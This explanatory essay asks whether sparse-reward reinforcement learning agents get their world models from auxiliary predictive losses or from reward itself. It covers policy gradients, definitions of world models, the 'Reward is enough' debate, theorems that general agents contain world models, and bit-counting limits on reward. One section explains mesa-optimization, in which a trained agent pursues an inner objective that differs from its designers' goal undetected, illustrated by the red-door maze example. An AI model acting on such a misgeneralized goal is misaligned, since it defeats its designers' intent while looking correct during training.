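# Auxiliary predictive losses and the origin of world models in sparse-reward agents

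## Sparse rewards, auxiliary losses and world models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, a number the environment returns after each action. In many tasks the reward is sparse, which means it is zero at nearly every step and often nonzero only when the agent succeeds at the end of an attempt. Sparse reward provides little training signal, yet many of these agents develop a world model, internal structure that represents the state of the environment and how actions change it.

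A sparse-reward agent's world model may come from auxiliary losses, which are training objectives that designers add to the reward objective, such as predicting what the agent will see next. A rival explanation is reward selection, the hypothesis that a structure arises because networks that have it earn more reward. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because a network with a world model might use it to search for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may not be the one its designers intended.

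### A maze with one reward

The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* uses a maze with 47 squares as an example. From each square the agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. Every move earns 0 except the move into the exit, which earns 1 and ends the episode. To bring the example closer to modern agents, suppose that the agent receives a small camera image instead of the number of its square, and that an episode stops after 200 moves if the agent has not found the exit by then.

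At step $t$ the agent receives an image $o_t$. The encoder $\phi$, the first layers of its neural network, turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, the features $z_t = \phi(o_t)$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ turns the features into a probability for each of the four moves. The agent draws a move $a_t$ from those probabilities, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next image. Training aims to raise the return,

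$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, 0.95 in this maze, makes distant rewards count for less. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return from a given state. If the agent is going to enter the exit on its fourteenth move from some square, the value of that square is $0.95^{13}$, or about 0.51.

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, including the encoder's. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how much a small change in it would change the training objective. Training computes this list backwards from the output, layer by layer, so an objective that applies to the policy's output also changes the encoder beneath it. For REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, write the update from one episode of $T$ steps as

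$$G_0\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid o_0) + G_1\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid o_1) + \dots + G_{T-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{T-1} \mid o_{T-1}) .$$

Each term makes the move that the agent took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed. If the agent never reaches the exit, every $G_t$ is zero, so the sum is zero and neither the policy nor the encoder changes. The chapter's agent needed about 1,700 moves to first find the exit. If its chance of finding the exit was roughly the same at every move, about one in nine 200-move episodes would succeed, and the rest would leave the network unchanged.

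Many methods subtract a learned value function's estimate of the return, called a baseline, from $G_t$. The difference can be nonzero even when every return is zero, so the policy can still change. Kumar and colleagues point out that these updates do not necessarily improve the policy. In the maze, a value network trained only on zero returns moves towards predicting zero everywhere, which it can do without the encoder distinguishing one square from another.

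The problem can also return after an agent has started to succeed. Kumar and colleagues trained bidding agents in a simulated auction where bids below 5 lose, and started them above that threshold. At one learning rate, all three runs of an agent with both a policy and a value function improved, then shifted to losing bids and stayed near zero reward for the rest of training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in a sparse-reward test, most groups of 32 attempts carried no signal early in training because all 32 had failed. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) prove under mild assumptions that the true policy gradient shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser, even when averaged over all possible episodes.

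Reward may be sparse because few courses of action earn it or because it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates these two conditions in a model simple enough to solve exactly, where an agent must end each episode close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the agent's initial distance from the target and with the number of spatial dimensions, but it does not grow with the number of time steps. Late reward only adds a phase in which the agent, already hitting the target, straightens its path. When the target varies a great deal with what the agent observes, the exponential slowdown becomes polynomial. The agent in this model commits to all its movements in advance and has separate parameters for each step, so the result applies only loosely to a maze. In a maze,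 the two conditions also occur together, because a smaller share of random walks complete a longer route.

### What an auxiliary loss adds

An auxiliary predictive loss can be added by giving the network a second output, which predicts the next image from the current features and the chosen move. This output is trained to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual images, which gives an error at every step until the predictions are right. A failed episode of 200 moves gives 200 errors, each summed over all the pixels of an image, whereas success or failure gives at most one bit. The gradient of the error also trains the encoder that the policy uses, so the features can improve before the agent has ever seen the exit. However, the layers that turn features into moves still have no signal about which way to go. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg,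 Mnih et al., 2016) introduced the UNREAL agent, which is based on the observation that sensory input contains many possible training targets even when reward is rare.

In their survey of the field, Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_i ,$$

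where each weight $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly one auxiliary loss counts. Most of the losses in use belong to one of three families.

A reconstruction loss trains a decoder $\psi$ to rebuild the observation from the features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \psi(\phi(o_t)) - o_t \rVert^2 .$$

Predicting the next image is similar to reconstructing the current one, since both targets consist of pixels, but prediction also requires information about what the agent's moves do. Both losses reward the encoder for keeping distractors, which are details that a network can predict or draw but that do not matter to the task, such as a clock on the maze wall. Echchahed and Castro list this as a common failure, especially when the part of the image that matters is small.

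Self-prediction replaces the next image with the agent's own next features. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, analyse a loss that, for a single observation, reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = \lVert g(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \bar\phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ predicts the next features from the present ones and the move. (If two squares look alike, the encoder needs the history of images and moves as input, and the formula keeps its shape.) Features that leave out the clock can now score perfectly. Unfortunately so can features that leave out everything: an encoder that outputs the same constant for every image makes the prediction trivial and the error zero. Researchers call this collapse. The bar over $\phi$ marks the usual countermeasure, a stop-gradient, which keeps a loss from changing chosen parameters. Here training treats the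 target features as fixed numbers, usually from a copy or a slowly updated average of the encoder, and adjusts only the prediction's side of the formula. Ni and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect that this can prevent collapse. A stop-gradient between the policy and the encoder has a different use: it keeps the reward from shaping the features at all, which lets an experimenter study the auxiliary loss alone.

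A contrastive loss trains the encoder to tell observations that belong together from ones that do not. In the maze, $o$ and $o^+$ could be views one move apart, and $o^-_1, \dots, o^-_N$ views from elsewhere. The common version, InfoNCE, is the average over such examples of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(\phi(o),\,\phi(o^+))}}{e^{\text{sim}(\phi(o),\,\phi(o^+))} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(\phi(o),\,\phi(o^-_i))}} ,$$

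with "sim" a measure of similarity between two feature lists. Constant features do badly here. They make all the similarities equal, and the loss is then $\log(N+1)$, the score of a blind guess among $N+1$ candidates. The price is that somebody has to choose the mismatched examples. Easy ones soon stop teaching the encoder anything, and very hard ones can hinder learning.

### Three meanings of "world model"

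"World model" has at least three meanings in this literature, and evidence that an agent has a world model in one sense may not be evidence that it has one in another.

In the weakest sense a world model is a set of features that encode the state. For the maze agent this would mean that a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can read off which square the agent is in. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this into a definition. Let $w$ be the true state of the world, $\alpha$ the camera, $f_1$ the network up to some layer, and $m(w)$ a simplified description of the world, such as the agent's coordinates on a floor plan. The layer contains a world model if some simple function $g$, for instance a linear one, satisfies

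$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = m(w)$$

to a good approximation. They add tests against trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the coordinates straight from the raw image. It is "emergent" only if none can read them from the network's output. It is "causal" if it helps to determine the output, which experimenters check by altering the activations and watching what changes. The test for emergence bears directly on auxiliary losses: if a designer trains a network to mark its position on a map, finding that position one layer below the output is no surprise.

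Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work. A transition model represents these effects by taking a state and a move and returning the next state. A network could encode its current square perfectly and still contain nothing that computes where "up" leads from there. In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually covers both the state and the effects of actions. A network that searches among plans needs both because it has to compare the results of moves the agent has not made.

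Learning a transition model does not ensure that an agent uses it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the model descriptive, because it predicts what would follow from an action, and the planner normative, because it picks actions that serve an objective. One model can serve many planners. The textbook maze shows how much planning can contribute. Its agent, Dyna-Q, keeps a table of the next square and reward it last observed for each square and move. Between real moves it picks stored entries at random and updates its values as if it had just made those moves. With 50 such planning steps per real move, the agent came close to its best performance in about three episodes, and with 5 steps in about five. With none it took about 25, and even a full table would not have helped because the agent never used it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about robots,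 which may not use a 3D model even if it looks accurate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise holds that a model which predicts future features moves towards planning when designers couple it to an explicit planning or control objective. People designed Dyna-Q's table and planner by hand, and experiments are needed to find out whether training can produce either inside an ordinary network.

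### How reward can reach the model

Reward can affect a world model by three routes, and an experiment that closes one may leave the others open.

Reward affects the world model most directly through the reward gradient, the parameter update that comes from the reward through the policy, the value function or a reward predictor. If one of these shares an encoder with the world model, the gradient changes the features the world model depends on, unless a stop-gradient blocks it.

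Reward also acts through data, because a policy trained on reward determines where the agent goes and therefore what its model can learn. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* describes a test of three agents in a second maze, where the only way to the exit runs round the left side of a barrier until a shorter path opens on the right after 3,000 steps. Two of the agents never switched to the shorter path. Their policies kept them on the old route, so their tabular models never recorded the opening, and more planning with those models made them even less likely to visit the right side. The agent that found the shortcut had a bonus for trying moves it had not made for a long time. Reward therefore determined what was missing from the models' record of which square follows which, even though no reward gradient ever changed that record.

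The designer also chooses the architecture, the auxiliary losses and their weights $\lambda_i$. Echchahed and Castro note that theory does not guarantee that an auxiliary task will help the main one, and that the weights need tuning. In practice, people try several settings and keep those whose agents score well, so they are selecting by reward across training runs. A world model trained entirely by a prediction loss may therefore be in the agent because designers selected for reward.

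### Learned optimization and the claims to test

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Ordinary training fits this definition because it searches through parameter settings. In reinforcement learning, its objective is generally the expected return. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ without this being visible during training. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and only testing it in a maze with blue doors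 would reveal which. The definition concerns internal structure, so an agent that reliably reaches the exit only because it has memorised the route is not a mesa-optimizer.

The idea that auxiliary losses explain world models, and that this matters for learned optimization, breaks into three claims:

1. A sparse reward is too thin a signal to build a world model.
2. Auxiliary losses do build one.
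3. Where the model came from makes a difference to the goals an agent learns.

The first claim is the easiest to refute, since a single agent trained on sparse reward alone that contained a transition model would disprove it in its general form. The vanishing gradient in the maze supports this claim only while the agent hardly ever succeeds; once successes are common, the reward gradient reaches the encoder. The second claim could hold even if the first failed, because a world model might have more than one sufficient cause. It also needs a definition of "world model", because a loss that makes features encode the agent's position does not by itself produce a transition model, let alone a planner. The third claim does not follow from the other two. If reward alone determines what an agent uses its model for, an agent that got its model from prediction could still end up with the same mesa-objective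 as one that got its model from reward.

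## Arguments from principle: whether maximising reward is enough to produce a world model

In *Reward is enough*, four DeepMind researchers (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) propose that every ability we associate with intelligence can be explained by how it helps an agent maximise reward. On this view, a good enough reward maximiser in a demanding environment would end up with a world model because it could not do well without one. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that sparse reward provides too little information to build a world model.

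### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

The argument starts from the abilities an agent needs to gain reward in its environment. A squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, know how to handle them, choose where to bury them and remember where they are. Any behaviour that keeps the squirrel well fed must therefore involve perception, knowledge, planning and memory. On this view, perception is useful because errors reduce reward, as when an animal mistakes a crocodile for a log.

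Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information internal to the agent, including whatever it uses to predict future observations. In a rich environment there is far more to know than an agent could store or a designer could build in, so the agent has to learn what its circumstances require. They also think the choice of reward matters little. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

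Their example closest to a sparse-reward agent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose reward in the board game Go is zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance attack against defence. But it is poor evidence about world models because its programmers gave it the rules of the game, which its search used to work out the position after each move.

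The hypothesis concerns behaviour that earns a lot of reward, regardless of what kind of agent produces it or how that agent came about. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop these abilities. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this takes, and they accept that learning can fail in some constructed environments. They also write that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback, and the maze agent has none until it first finds the exit.

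"Reward is enough" addresses the objection that reward provides too little information to learn from. It argues that an effective agent can use other signals from its experience to help it maximise reward. A value function gives feedback before the reward arrives, and a model-based agent learns to predict observations, or features of them, and plans with the predictions. Training these predictions in effect adds auxiliary losses. The title therefore has a weak reading, on which reward is the standard an agent has to meet and training may use any losses that help, and a strong reading, on which the agent learns only from the reward gradient. The paper does not defend the strong reading, which is the only one that conflicts with the idea that world models come from auxiliary losses.

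TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the paper offers no specific evidence and argues only that observed solutions are consistent with reward maximisation. This objection seems right for world models. A squirrel with a model of its forest would eat better than one without, but that advantage does not explain how the squirrel acquired the model.

### Can one number express the goal?

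Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reward being a single number. Designers can add several objectives together with fixed weights, but some good compromises are not optimal under any choice of weights. A single number also cannot represent a strict ranking in which any gain in safety outweighs every possible gain in speed. Silver and colleagues had treated problems with several objectives as special cases that a solution to the general problem would cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They grant that an agent could develop internal rewards, as animals developed taste, and that these might make a sparse signal denser, but they think it is more practical to design several rewards from the start.

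Mathematical work supports them on what reward can express. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of specifying a task and proves that each includes tasks no such reward captures. A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot on a circular track should always go clockwise or always go anticlockwise, and should never turn round. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both moves optimal at every point of the track, and then turning round is optimal as well. (The difficulty goes away if the state also records which direction the robot first chose.)

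*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that Markov rewards can express almost no tasks in three broad classes, including those with several objectives and those where risk matters. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet to be expressible as a reward, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these conditions exclude goals with options the agent cannot compare or trade off. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) still lists this as a limitation of Markov rewards.

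These results limit the goals a designer can express as a reward, but they do not limit what an agent learns from a given reward, and "reach the exit" is easy to express. A reward can also express a behaviour perfectly and give the agent no reason to model anything, because the agent only has to copy the behaviour. For example, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward of +1 when the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise can make any fixed rule for choosing an action in each state optimal.

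Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge and learning. But they also argue that an agent that has only ever observed one reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes. This matters for world models because if part of the environment never affects the reward, reward gives the agent no reason to learn how that part works.

### Lifetime learning and wishful thinking

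Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the DeepMind paper in *Reward Is Not Enough*. He considers the paper's hypothesis trivially true of evolution, viewed as a process that maximises reproductive fitness over generations. He considers it mostly false of the learning an animal does in its lifetime, because different parts of the brain learn from different signals. A young bird's motor system should get more reward when the song sounds better, while the system that decides between practising and foraging should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. A single reward cannot train both systems, and in birds they get separate signals.

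In another of Byrnes's examples, a noise wakes a camper, who opens his eyes and sees a large spider charging at him. If his brain then adjusted all its connections to make similar negative rewards less likely, he might become less keen on camping, which is the intended lesson. He might also learn to keep his eyes shut, or stop classifying such shapes as spiders. Byrnes concludes that an agent needs some parts that reward does not train, and he believes that low-level sensory processing in brains learns purely by prediction.

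The danger of wishful thinking is greatest when an agent computes its own reward, as a brain does. In the maze, the environment provides the reward, and an encoder that represents a dead end as a corridor doesn't help the agent reach the exit, so the reward gradient tends to correct mistakes that reduce reward. Wishful thinking becomes possible again if training increases a learned prediction of reward and the gradient also changes the encoder that supplies the prediction's inputs.

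Byrnes expects the reply that a system with several training signals is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. He says he would accept that, though he did not get that impression from the paper. The paper's passage on predicting observations allows this reply, but only on the weak reading.

### Features that reward builds slowly

Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, had already argued that reward is a poor signal for training features. They trained agents on Atari video games by reward alone, destroyed the output layers that produce the policy and the value estimate, and trained the agents again. The agents recovered far faster than they had first learned, even though they had to explore and improve their policies again, so learning the features must have taken up much of the original training. But the agents had learned those features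 from reward alone, so the experiment is evidence that reward can train features, though slowly.

Shelhamer and colleagues also tested what the reward-trained features contained. They froze the features and trained a new decoder on top to spot which image in a short sequence did not belong, which takes some knowledge of how the game moves. In four of six games, the decoder reached only 33% to 43% of the accuracy of a network trained on this task from the pixels up. Its accuracy in those games was therefore at most 43%, when guessing gives 25%. Relative to the specially trained network, the decoder's accuracy was 91% in Pong and 117% in Breakout. Shelhamer and colleagues call this indirect evidence, and a decoder can fail to find information that is present in another form. Still, the results suggest that reward alone often produces features that fit the task narrowly.

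Pretraining the encoder to predict rewards, detect misplaced images and infer actions made learning 2.7 times as data-efficient over the first 10 million training steps, but only 1.3 times over all 60 million. Final scores were between 99% and 111% of those of agents trained on reward alone. In these games, the auxiliary losses mostly sped up learning, which the reward-is-enough hypothesis does not rule out. But Atari games reward the player fairly often. Where reward is so rare that an agent trained on reward alone never starts learning, auxiliary losses can change the final result as well as the speed.

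### What Silver and Sutton have said since

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and they expect agents to plan with world models.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton named four parts of an intelligent agent, according to the summary *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026). These were a policy, a value function, a representation of the state and a transition model. He considered the transition model the most important part that large language models lack. In his account, reward is a small part of the stream of experience, and most learning consists of modelling what happened after each action. Sutton, a co-author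 of *Reward is enough*, thus describes an agent whose world model comes mainly from prediction. This fits the weak reading of the paper and is hard to reconcile with the strong one.

### A proof that general agents contain world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem rather than giving examples. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and at least two actions. The environment's rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so no action can permanently cut it off from any state. The agent takes a goal as an extra input and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.

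A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has to be competent, in the sense that for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Write $P$ for the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and $\hat P$ for the estimate that an outsider can extract from the agent's policy. For any $n$ above 1, the theorem guarantees that

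$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The experimenter extracts the world model by offering the agent a choice. Suppose the maze has a slippery floor, and from a certain square the move "up" succeeds 70% of the time. The agent has to return to this square and try "up" 100 times, after committing to one of two outcomes: at most $r$ successes, or more than $r$. When $r$ is small, a good agent commits to "more than $r$". As the experimenter raises $r$, the agent switches to "at most $r$" at 70, the median number of successes, and the experimenter can infer the probability from this switch. The experimenter repeats this for every square, move and result, without looking inside the network.

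For this 70% move and a maximum depth of 101, the formula allows an error of about 0.065 for a perfect agent and about 0.09 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could. In an ordinary maze, where each move always has the same result, $P$ is 0 or 1 and the permitted error is zero. The guarantee is weakest for rare events because the error can be large compared with a small $P$, so a good but imperfect agent may have learned almost nothing about unlikely results.

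Richens and colleagues prove that their theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its very next move, one can recover nothing useful about the transition probabilities from its policy. Such an agent only needs to know which move is most likely to work, not whether it works 40% or 90% of the time. This exception also distinguishes the theorem from the older good regulator theorem, often summarised as the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem counts a policy as a model even if it takes the same action in every state.

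They tried a simplified version of the extraction method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agent mastered deeper goals. Because the agent had learned from sequences of random actions, the experiment tests the extraction method, not whether trial and error for reward would produce such an agent.

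### Extensions to uncertain and forgetful agents

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to both conditions and shows that choices between two subgoals are enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also requires competence only on average across a set of tasks, rather than on each task.

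His proofs turn prediction into betting. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions, and it succeeds if the bet is right. Let $m$ be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and $w$ the agent's chance of choosing the worse bet. The agent's regret $\delta$, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible success rate, is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m} .$$

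If the event has a probability of 0.9, an agent that picks the worse bet a tenth of the time has a regret of about 0.09. At a probability of 0.55, the same error rate gives a regret of only about 0.02. An agent with low average regret must therefore get the clear-cut predictions right, but it can be imprecise about events whose probability is close to 0.5.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two squares look identical, and an event has probability 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the routes to them must bet the same way in both, so its average regret on these bets is at least 0.44. To do better, it has to remember something about how it got there.

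These simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting can leave the actual probabilities undetermined when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. An experimenter can recover them by asking the agent to choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds. Nayebi's results also depend on the set of tasks, since no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction that its tasks never test.

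### From a capable agent back to its training

The theorems do not apply to the maze agent because it has only one goal. It can reach the exit perfectly using a table that lists one move per square, and such a table contains no information about where the other three moves lead. The theorems would apply to an agent rewarded for a single outcome only if earning that reward required it to handle many goals. Silver and colleagues expect this to be true in a rich environment, but the theorems cannot establish that it is.

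Even for an agent with many goals, the proof concerns what information the policy contains. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without computing the next state from the present one. A much smaller network would have to compress that information somehow, and a transition model is one plausible way to do so, but the theorem does not require one.

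The proof also does not show which loss put the information there. It applies to any sufficiently competent agent, whether that agent was trained with a predictive loss, trained by reward alone or programmed by hand as a planner. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path to general agents", which is true if it means that every general agent has a model. It does not follow that designers have to add a component for learning one.

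Even when reward favours a world model, training may not find one. The theorems assume an agent that is already capable, which an agent at the start of training is not. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve the objective locally, so a policy that never reaches the exit gets no useful updates from reward, however valuable a world model would be later. Vastola and Rajan's exponential slowdown occurred in a model where a good policy existed all along. A partial world model may also earn no more reward than none at all, in which case reward does not favour developing it further.

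The theorems show that if an agent trained on reward alone becomes competent across a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains information about transitions, even without an auxiliary loss. Whether such agents exist is a question for experiments. The kind of reward also matters, because an agent rewarded for each correct bet receives something very close to a prediction loss. Success on tasks like Nayebi's would therefore be weak evidence about an agent rewarded only for reaching an exit.

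### The evolution analogy

Evolution is the most ambitious example of sparse feedback producing minds with world models. Silver and colleagues describe reproductive success as one possible reward signal and suggest that maximising it may explain the brain a baby is born with. Trial-and-error learning during life would then explain the adult brain.

It is debatable whether evolution maximises a reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes replication as a process with no objective and no scalar optimum. It treats drives such as hunger as minimum requirements that an animal must meet to stay alive but need not maximise. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises for fitness but deny that animals do. Animals seek food, water and company, and reproduce as a result, without necessarily representing reproduction as a goal.

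Even if fitness counts as a reward, the analogy has the same gaps as the theorems. Natural selection acted on genes, and the genes built brains that learn. If Byrnes is right about sensory processing, much of what those brains know about the world comes from prediction. Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* summarises a similar point from the interviewer's later essay on his conversation with Sutton. In animal learning, an outer loop of reinforcement learning favours an inner learning system that models the world from observations and does not rely only on a reward at the end. If evolution is that outer loop, selection for reward produced the world model indirectly, through a learning rule.

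Evolution tests many genomes in parallel, and a mutation can also change things that gradient descent does not, such as how a brain is wired or what signal a region learns from. A training run adjusts a network's parameters under losses that the designer has fixed, so it cannot add a predictive loss that the designer left out. A network with memory might develop its own way of learning within an episode, but gradient descent would have to find that too. Evolution is more like a designer choosing among training setups. The designer may keep a predictive loss because it increases reward, but the predictive loss is still what trains the world model.

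## Information theory: how much a scalar reward can teach

A competent agent's policy contains information about its environment that training has to put into the network. Information theory lets us measure how much of that information a reward can supply. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reward that indicates only success or failure supplies at most one bit per episode, however long the episode is.

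### The information in a success or a failure

Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its episodes and receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An event with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so rare events carry more. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand episodes, a success carries about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information per episode, called the entropy of the outcome:

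$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.001$ this is about 0.011 bits, so the agent needs almost 90 episodes to collect one bit. The amount peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$, then falls as the agent improves further, to about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99%. The untrained maze agent finds the exit in roughly one out of nine 200-move episodes, so it gets about half a bit per episode.

A weak learner gets much more information from seeing the correct answer than from having a guess marked right or wrong. If it assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.001, seeing that answer provides about 10 bits, nearly 900 times the average from having one guess marked. At $p = 0.5$, both kinds of feedback provide 1 bit. Reward is therefore at its greatest disadvantage when the agent knows least, as any agent does when it starts learning a world model from scratch.

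### From LeCun's cake to bits per token

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made this comparison famous with a cake. In the 2016 version, quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He used "unsupervised learning" to mean predicting parts of the input from other parts, such as the next frames of a video.

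*A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) estimates how much information each kind of learning receives. Pure reinforcement learning gets "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning gets 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and prediction gets millions. *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) repeats these figures but calls prediction self-supervised learning. The 2017 slides also quote an argument from Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain needs around $10^5$ constraints per second, which Hinton thinks only perception can supply.

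"Millions of bits" is a generous estimate, and one of the 2017 slides includes the caveat "But these are unreliable bits!" Much of a video frame is noise or detail that nobody could predict from earlier frames. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss this problem in a later interview, *Learning Abstractions*, and LeCun's answer is a form of self-prediction. The predictable detail is also limited. Once the maze agent knows where every move leads, further images carry no new information about the maze, however many pixels they have.

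Text allows a more careful count of bits. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has learned how common each token is needs only about 11, and one that also uses the context needs about 3 for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, which leaves room for 3 bits per token.

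Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and only after the model has written its whole solution. Ord notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition maths problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which would give less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that the information gained per hour of training drops overall by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

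### Why the limit is per episode

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote with colleagues at the company in 2025, contains a short proof that the limit does not depend on the length of the episode or the size of the network. It concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, in the version where a single number scores the whole episode. That number is the advantage $A$, the reward minus a baseline. If $\tau$ is the record of the episode, the update is

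$$G = A \cdot S, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

Let $R$ be the unknown rule that decides which episodes earn reward, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Given everything that happened earlier in training, $S$ reveals nothing about $R$, because the agent's own policy produced the episode without knowing how it would score. Then

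$$I(G; R) \le I(S, A; R) = I(A; R \mid S) \le H(A).$$

The first step holds because calculating $G$ from $S$ and $A$ cannot create information. The last step holds because a variable cannot carry more information than its entropy. If $A$ can take $B$ values, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits, which is 1 bit when the only outcomes are success and failure. When the initial policy never earns any reward, $A$ never varies, so its entropy is zero and the agent learns nothing about $R$.

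The method can't do better because the same $A$ multiplies the gradient for every step. An episode of 200 moves might contain one mistake, but the update makes all 200 moves more likely or all less likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes this as a major weakness of reinforcement learning, which teaches a fixed number of bits per episode however many tokens the model wrote.

The proof limits an update to at most one bit of information about the reward rule, but it does not strictly limit what the update can carry about the environment. For a language model doing maths, the difference hardly matters, since the model wrote everything after the question. In the maze, however, the environment produces the images, and $S$ depends on them. An update after a success can therefore carry more than one bit about the maze, including traces of what the agent saw along its route.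 Without a baseline, a failed episode multiplies $S$ by zero, so the update carries none of this information. After a success, the update uses the images to make the same moves more likely in the same places, but it has no term for predicting where other moves would have led.

### Learning with very small updates

If reward supplies so few bits, a model should be able to absorb them by changing very few numbers. Schulman's team tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, formed as the product of two thin matrices. The addition's rank sets how thin they are, and the minimum rank is 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the rank-1 additions have about 3 million parameters in total.

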